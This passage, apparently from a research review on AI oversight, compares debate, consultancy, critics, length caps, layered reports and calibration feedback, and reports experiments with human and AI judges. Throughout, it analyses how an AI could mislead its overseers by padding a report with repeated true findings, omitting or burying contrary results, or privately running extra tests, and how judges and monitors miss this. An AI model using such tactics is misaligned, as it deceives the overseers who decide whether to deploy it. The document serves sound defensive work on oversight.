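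The size of these gaps depends on how people understood the confidence scale, which was labelled from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" rather than in probabilities. A pure guess between two statements has a 50% chance of being right, but some people who were guessing may have answered 0. If everyone used the scale that way, a rating of 60 would mean an 80% chance, and the gap would go from 27 to 38 points with consultancy and from 38 to 26 with debate. Whether the ratings are read this way or as probabilities, consultancy increased overconfidence and debate reduced it.

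A second difficulty is that the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, with more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p ≈ 0.25 on a simple comparison of the proportions). The difference in improvement is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.03 on a similar comparison, uncorrected for multiple tests).

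The changes in people's answers also favour debate over consultancy. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one. People seem to have often followed the consultant whichever side it took, and to have become more confident either way.

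Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, so they had no direct argument to rely on. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance, and their mean confidence was close to their accuracy, at 57.1.

### Confidence as a filter after debate

An overseer could act only on the judgments they feel sure about and send the rest for further checks. Carro and colleagues tried this on judgments that people made after reading debates, pooling the debate group with participants who went on to discuss the question in groups. Without a filter, 61.3% of the judgments were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among judgments with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85, but only 27.6% of judgments reached 85. Judgments below 85 were right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

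People's confidence after a debate helps predict whether they are right (discrimination), but it may be poorly calibrated. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, so if they meant their ratings as probabilities, they were overconfident by at least 10 points. An overseer who relied only on these high-confidence judgments would also need another way to decide nearly three quarters of the cases.

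It is unclear how much of this discrimination comes from debate. The researchers report the filter only for judgments made after debates, and confidence after consultancy might also partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The filter would fail against padding like that in the worked example, which leaves the overseer equally sure about the safe and unsafe systems that passed the trial.

### Votes and discussions

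Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers as votes. The share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the voter's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This was the best result of any procedure the researchers tried with people, but it was correct for just two more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

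Discussion did less well. In one condition, small groups of people read a debate, answered alone, and then talked it over online for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When one person discussed the question with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and their confidence rose by 5. Discussion seems to have had much the same effect as the later instalments of Oskamp's case history, which made judges more confident but hardly more accurate. An overseer who wants several opinions would therefore do better to collect them before the judges talk to each other.

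### AI judges

Debate helped the AI judges much less. Of the five proprietary models that judged debates from their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6 points after debate, just short of significance, and by a significant 8 points after consultancy. Its confidence fell slightly both times, but less than its accuracy, so it became more overconfident.

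The smallest models did worst. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy, while its confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition. Much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed a similar drop, from 83.3% to 42.4%. An AI judge of this kind should see each debate in both orders, and an overseer should distrust any verdict that changes with the order.

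Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, since they started at around 85% or higher, so a debate could do little except confuse them. Human participants knew much less about the topics, so they had more to learn.

To imitate judges who start out mistaken, the researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This made confidence a misleading way to filter verdicts. In the panel experiments, which mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true general belief but between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with a false one. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones, so keeping only the confident verdicts would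 make the results worse. Instructing a model to hold a belief is an artificial way to create a prejudice, but the result is still a reason for caution about filtering an AI overseer's verdicts by confidence, because the overseer can't adjust its confidence for a false belief it hasn't detected.

Adding AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after their discussion.

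### When a critic's stance helps an AI judge

Debaters in these experiments had to defend whichever statement the researchers gave them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed that constraint. One AI, the proposer, answered a question and argued for its answer. A second AI, the critic, decided whether to agree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own answer and the judge heard no critic.

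This fairer form of consultancy is called *open consultancy*. In the usual form, the consultant often defends an answer it would reject if asked directly. That makes one-sided argument look worse than it would be in practice, because an AI reporting on its own work normally believes its answer, or at least produced it.

The study tested five pairs of models and scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct answers and how well they identify incorrect ones. Adding a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the pairs that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Endorsing wrong answers is the error that matters most to an overseer who approves work. Consultancy had made judges more inclined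 to agree with the proposer in general.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions have to hold for debate to help:

1. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the answer without a critic.
2. The judge must check what the critic claims instead of merely summarising it as testimony.

Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved, and both failed in the other two. The judge gpt-oss-20b, for example, did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It apparently used the disagreement as a substitute for its own checking. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the study can't show what happens when only one is met, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But an overseer could test for both conditions in advance, on cases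 with known answers.

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. A second consultant did not help in the same way, so the gain came from independent checking, not just from more computing power. With only opening statements, the procedure is very similar to the critic models discussed earlier, except that the critic takes a side.

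The study measured how accurate the judges' verdicts were, but not how confident the judges were, so it doesn't show whether a critic makes an AI judge less overconfident.

### Earlier experiments and familiar claims

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 suggest that debate is most useful for getting evidence to a judge who would not otherwise see it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could consult a source text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues confirmed this with language models as debaters. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks with no hidden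 text and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19, on which people are likely to have firmer opinions. The judges could not read the underlying scientific articles and relied on what the AIs told them. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in that study even with AI judges, but people's accuracy improved less than in Carro and colleagues' own study. AI judges also assessed 184 claims about climate change. Because 146 of these were true, a judge that called every claim true would have been right 79% of the time, which makes high accuracy on that set less impressive.

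### When the AI is usually right

In ordinary oversight, the overseer knows what the AI concluded and has reason to think it is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in two experiments, telling people that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then gave a new probability. Half of them first read two arguments by a 2023 version of GPT-4, one for each answer, in effect a debate with one turn per side.

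People who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, but the researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments. The model alone got 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

Reading both arguments also made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other group. Someone who began at even odds would end up 74% sure of the model's answer instead of 83%. This caution helped when the model was wrong, but the model was right three times in four. Overall, readers of both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability,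 so lower is better) of 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group. The arguments appear to have reduced justified confidence as well as unjustified confidence. An opponent of this sort would probably be more useful with a model that made more mistakes.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Neither group saw arguments for both sides.

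The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. The lists of research questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten people who worked without AI also got 73%.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, which differed in a single word. GPT-4 explained that word, and also said that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". One of the suggested research questions was whether this was correct. Someone who looked it up would find that GPT-4 was right, but this wouldn't help them choose between the translations, because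 both began with the same words.

Both experiments used models from 2023. Newer models argue more skilfully for both right and wrong answers, so reading both sides could now have a larger or smaller effect.

### From false answers to truthful padding

These studies bear only indirectly on an AI that pads its reports with true statements, because in most of the studies one debater was defending a falsehood. For example, one debater falsely claimed that commercial supersonic aircraft had never worked, and its opponent could answer that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Debate may have improved people's accuracy mainly by giving them facts like this one, which contradict a false claim, and a report padded with true statements contains no such claim.

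People's own questioning would also be less effective if all the model's statements were true. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of those cases, the person had drawn contradictions out of the model, combined information from several lines of questioning, or both. True statements cannot contradict each other, so an overseer would have to notice that they overlap.

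None of these experiments varied only the amount of repetition in the evidence. A direct test would give overseers the same findings in a plain report and in a padded one, with and without an opponent, and ask them for probabilities. If the opponent worked, overseers who had one would give the same probabilities for both reports. The 100-word limit in Carro and colleagues' study left debaters little room for padding, so overconfidence might fall less in debates without a limit.

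### Reading time and abandoned answers

A debate of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed, twice as long as the consultant's 300 words. That is little time to spend on a decision about deploying an AI system, but a lot for a reviewer who grades hundreds of answers a day. If the results with AI judges carry over to people, the opening statements may be enough, which would cut the reading to about a third. No experiment described here tested whether opening statements are enough for human judges.

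Debate also makes some overseers give up a correct answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, people abandoned 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. If these rates were the same for every overseer, debate would improve the accuracy of those who were initially right less than about 77% of the time and reduce the accuracy of those who were right more often. The 77% figure is very rough, because it depends on just four abandoned answers and people may abandon fewer right answers on questions they know well.

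Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. It abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers, almost exactly the same share as people did, but it started with only 28 wrong answers and corrected 5 of them. GPT-5.2 abandoned 2 of its 168 right answers and corrected 13 of its 30 wrong ones, so a judge with a high starting accuracy can still benefit. Before asking its overseers to read debates, an organisation could use cases with known answers to measure how often they abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. It could then reserve debate for the kinds of case they often get wrong.

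## Fixed limits on the length of a report

Critics and debate opponents add to what the overseer has to read. A *length budget* reduces it by capping in advance the number of words, items or turns in a report. This leaves the AI less room for repetition, and it takes little compute because it doesn't require a second model. But the AI still chooses what to include, so the overseer has to work out what that choice implies.

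### Caps on words, claims and turns

A cap on words is the easiest to enforce because software can count them, but word count is a poor measure of evidence. The padded safety report from the worked example fits into 17 words: "Passed day-long trial. No prohibited actions in the morning or afternoon. Copied no files. Kept logs on." An honest account of three independent tests, with what each covered and how often unsafe systems pass it, could easily take 100. A 50-word cap would therefore force cuts to the honest report but not to the padded one.

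A cap on the number of claims is closer to what matters, but somebody has to decide what counts as one claim. The sentence "The system ran all day without copying its files or switching off its logs" makes at least three. If the overseer counts sentences, the AI can pack several claims into each. If a model splits the sentences into claims, it may count the same finding more than once.

A cap on turns limits the number of exchanges between the AI and the overseer, or between two debaters. It doesn't limit how much each turn contains, which may be why the debates in Carro and colleagues' study also had a word limit. A turn cap also restricts the overseer's questions, and it can end a debate before one side has answered the other's last objection.

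An organisation can set one cap for all reports of a certain kind, which is predictable but ignores how much evidence a particular case needs. An overseer who knows enough about a case can set a cap for it individually. A cap that the AI sets for itself offers no protection. A penalty on length during training favours shorter reports without fixing a maximum. If the overseer can ask for more after reading the report, the cap limits only the initial report.

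### The worked example under a cap

The padded report contains one real finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 and four repeats of it, each of which the overseer counts as having a ratio of 1.5. The honest report contains three independent findings, each with a ratio of 3. The table shows what the overseer would believe under different caps if the AI puts its strongest items first.

| Maximum number of items | Belief after the padded report | Belief after the honest report |
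|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Correct belief | 75.0% | 96.4% |

The overseer approves a system at 90% confidence. A two-item cap prevents the wrong approval but lowers justified confidence in the honest report by 6.4 percentage points, to exactly 90%. A three-item cap would also prevent the wrong approval, without lowering justified confidence in the honest report.

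That works only because the honest report happens to have three findings. If another honest report had six independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would together justify 91.9% confidence. A three-item cap would leave the overseer at only 77.1%, with less trust in this report than in the padded one. Caps do the most harm when the evidence comes in many small pieces.

A cap does little to prevent omission. If the AI is also withholding the contrary finding, the overseer's belief should be 50%, but a two-item cap only lowers it from 93.8% to 81.8%. The contrary finding stays hidden because the AI has no reason to use one of its two items on it. Omissions may even become harder to notice, because an overseer who might wonder why a long report never mentions a standard test would expect a two-item report to leave most things out.

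### Two arguments about five tests

How much an overseer can learn from a short report depends on their rule for interpreting it. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a listener who has to choose between two options and has time for only two arguments. Each of five aspects of the case supports one of the options, and the listener wants to choose the option that most of them support. Each aspect is equally likely to support either option, independently of the others. Two debaters know all five aspects and want opposite outcomes. They cannot lie, and each can reveal only aspects that support their own side.

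In oversight, the aspects could be five equally important safety tests, with a system deserving approval if it passes at least three. An AI argues for approval whatever the results, and its opponent argues for rejection. There are 32 equally likely combinations of passes and failures, so a rule can be judged by how many of them lead the overseer to the wrong decision. With room for three arguments, the overseer could always decide correctly by asking the AI to show three passes.

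Suppose only the AI speaks, and the overseer approves a system if the AI can show any two passes. The AI then wins approval for every system with exactly two passes, so the overseer makes 10 mistakes. An overseer who ignored the AI and looked at two results themselves would have to toss a coin whenever they saw one pass and one failure, and would also make 10 mistakes on average.

Suppose the overseer puts tests 1, 2 and 3 in one group and tests 4 and 5 in another, and requires two passes from the same group. A system with three passes always has two in the same group, so the overseer never rejects a good system. The overseer wrongly accepts a system with only two passes if both are in the same group, which is true of four of the ten possible pairs. The number of mistakes falls from 10 to 4, although the report is no longer than before. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single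 speaker does better.

Adding an opponent helps only if the opponent speaks second. If the AI and its opponent each reveal one result at the same time, even the best rule leads to 5 mistakes. If the AI cites a pass and the opponent then answers with a failure, the best rule leads to 3. The next table gives one rule that leads to only 3 mistakes.

| Pass that the AI cites | Failures that defeat it |
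|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or 4 |

For example, the AI can safely cite test 1 only if the system also passed test 2. The overseer wrongly approves a system that passed only tests 1 and 2, or only tests 3 and 4, and wrongly rejects one that passed only tests 1, 3 and 5.

The rule seems strange because a failure on test 3 doesn't defeat a pass on test 1, even though the two tests are equally important. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* explains that if the system had failed test 2, the opponent would have cited that failure and won, so citing test 3 instead reveals that the system passed test 2. The system therefore has two passes and one failure, and it deserves approval unless it failed both remaining tests, which has a probability of one in four. The overseer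 still has good reason to follow the rule after hearing the arguments, so the rule doesn't depend on a promise they would later want to break.

People seem to expect listeners to reason this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The other side had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday, perhaps because skipping it would look like an admission that Wednesday's programmes favoured the other side. But the students were choosing how to persuade someone, so this doesn't show that an overseer would notice a gap in an AI's report.

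An overseer would also struggle to apply a rule that needs a table. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a debate about five cities, two of them in the Far East. If the second speaker has to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the listener makes 7 mistakes. The listener makes only 4 if a single speaker has to present two cities from the same group. When the rules must be simple enough to put into words, the overseer may make fewer mistakes with one speaker than with a debate.

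Mistakes disappear if the cap applies to what the overseer has to check rather than to what the AI may claim. The AI names three tests it claims the system passed, and the opponent wins by showing that the system failed one of them, so the overseer verifies at most one result. Mistakes also disappear if the two-argument limit stays but the first speaker may concede an aspect and can win the debate by doing so. An AI may therefore reveal more in the same space if it can gain by admitting a failure. Both versions need an opponent who knows all the results.

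### Discounting selected evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein's model also shows how much an overseer should discount evidence that an AI has selected, and how a rule about selection can reduce that discount. If someone checks two of the five tests at random and finds two passes, the system deserves approval unless it failed the other three, so the probability that it deserves approval is 87.5%. An AI that selects the tests can show two passes in 26 of the 32 possible combinations of results, but only 16 of those deserve approval, so the probability is 61.5%. Under the rule that both passes must come from the same group, the AI can show them in 20 combinations, including all 16 that deserve approval, so the probability is 80%.

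Glazer and Rubinstein describe an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker may reveal only one of several equally informative signals. The listener's best rule is to put the signals in a fixed order and take the speaker's choice to mean that every signal earlier in that order was unfavourable.

Suppose a system takes three independent tests with the pass rates from the worked example, 90% for safe systems and 30% for unsafe ones, and the AI may choose one result to report. An overseer who starts at 50% and takes a reported pass at face value will become 75% confident that the system is safe. But 99.9% of safe systems and 65.7% of unsafe ones pass at least one of the three tests, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5 and the overseer should be 60% confident. If the AI could choose from ten tests, a reported pass would justify only 51% confidence.

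With a fixed order, the AI's best choice is always to report the earliest test the system passed, so the overseer can infer that the system failed any earlier ones. A reported pass on the first test therefore justifies the full 75% belief, a pass on the second justifies 30%, and a pass on the third justifies 6%. The overseer must know which tests exist, so the method doesn't protect against an AI that runs extra tests in private and reports the best result.

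The best rule is harder to find in larger problems. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies a receiver who announces in advance which evidence they will accept. Committing to a good rule can make the receiver right up to twice as often as in the worst equilibrium without commitment. But unless NP-complete problems have efficient solutions, no efficient method can guarantee the receiver much more than half the success rate of the best rule. The receiver could get half that rate by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often. Some problems are much easier, including those in which each acceptable case has one piece of evidence that is hardest for unacceptable cases to match.

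### Rewarding the side with more evidence

Under a cap, a side with plenty of evidence and a side with very little may submit reports of the same length. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who asks two economists with opposite views on the minimum wage for four historical cases each. One economist has 32 supporting cases to choose from and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the number of cases submitted which economist has more. The paper suggests a way to tell the two sides apart.

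If the politician announced a preference for countries with seven-letter names, the economist with 32 cases would be more likely to be able to satisfy it, even though it has nothing to do with wages.

A more systematic version uses a random ranking. The first economist can submit 35,960 different sets of four cases and the second only 70. The politician ranks all of these sets at random, publishes the ranking, and sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist submits their best available set, so the chance that the less well-supported one wins is

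70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2%

If each economist could submit only one case, the chance would be 8 / (32 + 8), or 20%. With this type of rule, slightly relaxing a very tight cap can greatly reduce the number of mistakes.

If the economists also know each other's cases, a more elaborate rule identifies the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time. The politician highlights some sets at random and decides in advance, also at random, which highlighted set beats which. The economist with more sets can almost always find one that beats everything the other could submit. Written out in full, the rule would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that determining whether a given debate has an error-free rule is NP-complete.

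These rules count the available items whether or not they are independent, which makes them seriously vulnerable to padding. An AI that divided its day-long trial into 24 hourly results would have 24 items to choose from but only one real finding. The overseer would have to count whole tests instead. The AI would also have to finish testing before the overseer announced the ranking, because otherwise it could keep running tests until one ranked highly.

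### Short and long explanations

A cap on length can reduce unwarranted confidence only to the extent that length causes it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding explanations to predictions, with mean confidence rising from 3.61 to 3.81. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), mean confidence did not differ significantly whether people saw one of two types of explanation or none, staying between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

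*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, found that the length of an AI's answers did not predict how persuasive they were. This is weak evidence against caps, because the average length differed by only 21 words between conditions. A cap that cut 300 words to 50 would be a much larger change.

Longer text may also be harder to understand. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. The researchers did not vary the length, so the longest responses may have gone to the most confused students. The finding on concrete elaboration still suggests that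 a word cap could do harm if the AI met it by cutting concrete examples.

A cap on length could remove a useful sign that an answer is wrong, because a shorter explanation has less room for contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictions.

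A length limit should at least save the overseer time. Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to decide when they read extremely persuasive explanations, though response times varied widely.

### What AI summaries omit or overstate

AI summaries can be accurate and still leave out a lot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. Each model left out between 64 and 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, but made at most 7 false or distorted statements. The models also included between 51 and 62 correct pieces of information that the experts had left out, so some of the omissions reflect a different choice of what to mention. This pattern suggests that an overseer who checked each statement in a summary would miss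 most of its differences from an expert's account.

Using a model to check the summary may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes "omission blindness" in models that evaluate AI-written clinical notes, meaning that they check what a note contains and overlook what is missing. Human readers may also miss omissions. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists said that a lack of errors and omissions was a feature of summaries they suspected an AI had written. The summaries may have been good, or fluent writing may have made them look complete.

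A short statement can also mislead by being too strong. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that language models tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise when they summarise research. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that AI research agents frequently write oversimplified conclusions that the evidence they cite doesn't support.

Human authors also drop qualifications when they are short of space. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals.

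Few of these studies varied the length of the text, so they don't show that a tighter cap causes more exaggeration. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did vary it, by having a model answer 50 questions briefly, neutrally and at length. It then scored how well the source documents supported each answer. The short answers scored best at first, but only because they contained fewer claims to verify. After a correction for length, the long answers scored 0.824 and the short ones 0.714. An overseer may therefore conclude too much from seeing no errors in short reports.

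In the worked example, the most important fact after the pass itself is that unsafe systems pass the trial 30% of the time. An AI held to a short report might write only "passed the day-long safety trial". An overseer who guessed that unsafe systems pass 10% of the time would then give the result a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 3 and approve the system at 90% confidence. Leaving out the 30% figure could do almost as much harm as adding four repeats.

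Tight caps may also favour conclusions that are quick to explain. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) summarises a working paper by Levy and Razin in which two advocates bid for two slots of a decision-maker's attention. One option takes one slot to understand and the other takes both. The simple option always wins when the advocates bid for one slot at a time, and wins three quarters of the time when they bid for both at once. With more than three slots, the complicated option can win more often if the decision-maker usually prefers it after understanding both options. Similarly, a report needs only one slot to say that a system passed its trial, but may need a second to explain a danger that the trial could not have detected.

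A sensible remedy is to cap only the number of findings and require the AI to give each test's known error rate and main limitation in a fixed format. The overseer would have more to read, but the AI would have no incentive to cut the details that determine how far to trust each finding.

### Caps that adapt to the case

A fixed cap wastes space on simple cases and leaves too little for complicated ones. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani et al., 2026) studies how to divide a limited amount of information across cases, though its budget limits how many cases come with advice from a machine-learning model rather than how long the advice is. The paper defines the *value of information* as how much seeing the advice reduces a person's chance of a mistake. It proves that the best policy shows advice where this value is highest and never where it is negative.

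In tests on existing data, always showing people advice about whether emails were fraudulent lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. A policy that showed advice in at most 30% of cases raised accuracy to about 81%. Advice usually helped with noisy photographs, and always showing it raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The selective policy reached about 86% when it could show advice in at most 90% of cases.

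Giving advice where it was most useful worked better than giving it on the hardest cases. On the emails, a policy based on a classifier's uncertainty never beat giving no advice, because advice doesn't necessarily help with a hard case. An organisation with adaptive caps should likewise allow longer reports where the extra evidence improves decisions. It could learn where that happens from cases with known answers that people have judged with both short and long reports. Its estimates of the improvement would have to be good, since Giacchetta and colleagues show that a policy based on poor estimates can do worse than giving no information.

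They also ran two experiments, with 545 people in total, to compare this policy with letting people request advice themselves. Each person classified 20 items and could receive advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. On the photographs, people got 80% right under the policy and 77% when they requested advice themselves (p = 0.025). On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference.

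The policy seems to have improved discrimination, meaning how much more confident people were in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On the emails, this gap was 0.71 points when the policy decided whether people saw the advice and 0.43 points when they decided for themselves (p = 0.005). The difference was similar on the photographs, but significant only on items without advice. The policy never selected which parts of the advice to show, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a capped report should contain.

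The simplest adaptive cap lets the overseer ask for more, but people may not ask often enough. Participants could get advice on 14 photographs but requested it for an average of 6. Giacchetta and colleagues had encouraged them to ask only when they needed it, which may partly explain the difference. People took advice more seriously when they had requested it. On the emails, they followed requested advice 96% of the time, compared with 85% when the policy supplied it.

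Asking for more is also risky if the AI chooses what to add. Suppose the overseer reads a two-item version of the padded report, feels 81.8% confident, and asks for another item because their confidence is below the approval threshold. Another repeat raises it to 87.1%, and the next to 91.0%, which is enough for approval. The cap doesn't limit the report if the overseer keeps extending it until they feel sure. They should instead name the evidence they want, such as a different test or the strongest reason to reject the system.

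### Layered reports and retrieval

A *layered report* has a short summary above details that the overseer can open. It can be as quick to read as a capped report without losing any information. The safety report could have one line for each test, with the result and the error rate. The four repeated statements would sit under the day-long trial, much as they would if a critic collapsed repeats.

The main risk is that the AI puts the contrary finding in a lower layer, where few overseers will look. The overseer's belief would then be as wrong as if the AI had omitted the finding, though the AI could claim to have disclosed everything. One solution is to let the testing software write the top layer, so that every test appears there whatever the result. Another is for overseers to open sections at random. If an AI hides a contrary finding in one of the ten sections of every report, opening one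 random section per report has an 88% chance of exposing at least one such finding within 20 reports. This would discourage a habit of hiding findings, but would usually miss a finding hidden in any single report.

An overseer who opens a lower layer of the report may benefit more from the original test record than from further explanation by the AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that links to sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both.

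With *retrieval on request*, the overseer searches the underlying material instead of opening details that the AI has arranged. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which studies tools for checking AI answers, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model's explanation supported them. An overseer who reads passages from the original records instead might avoid some of this overreliance.

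Retrieval gives the overseer more control over which evidence they see, but they still have to choose the right search. Searching for "day-long trial" would return the pass and the four statements that follow from it, but finding the contrary result would take a search for every test the system failed, and the AI must not be able to alter the records.

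## Calibration feedback for overseers

Calibration feedback teaches overseers how far to trust their own confidence, whereas critics, debate opponents and length limits change what overseers read. An organisation gives overseers reports on systems that it already knows to be safe or unsafe, and they state the probability that each system is safe. It then shows them how often they were right at each level of confidence. If an overseer said "90%" about 50 systems and 38 of them were safe, they were right 76% of the time at that level, and they can say 76% the next time they feel 90% sure.

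### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of such judgments is the Brier score. If f is the stated probability that an answer is correct, and d is 1 when it is correct and 0 when it isn't, then

Brier score = average of (f − d)²

Lower scores are better. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, explain that the score has three components:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

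Calibration error and resolution are calculated by grouping the judgments by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share correct. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share correct. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Variability is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share correct, so it depends only on the cases.

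The table applies this to the four imaginary overseers from the first section, who each judged 100 answers, 60 of them correct. The last column gives the score each overseer would get after replacing every stated probability with the hit rate at that level.

| Overseer | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score | Score after perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
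| B: 90% on everything | 0.090 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| C: 90% if correct, 80% if wrong | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0 |
| D: 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Calibration feedback can remove the first component of the score but doesn't directly affect the second. It would therefore make C's score perfect, but B's would still be no better than A's.

### Kinds of feedback

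*Outcome feedback* tells people after each judgment whether they were right. *Calibration feedback* summarises many judgments, usually as a graph of hit rates. Stone and Opel also describe *environmental feedback*, which is information about the task itself, such as the fact that a high fever often accompanies pneumonia. An overseer who learns to recognise repeated evidence is getting environmental feedback.

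A *statistical correction* doesn't require the overseer to learn anything. If the overseer's 90% judgements have been right 76% of the time, the organisation records 76% whenever they say "90%". This works only while the overseer's habits stay the same. If they learn about the correction and start lowering their figures, the organisation will correct for the same overconfidence twice. A correction also leaves the AUC unchanged as long as higher stated confidence still goes with a higher hit rate.

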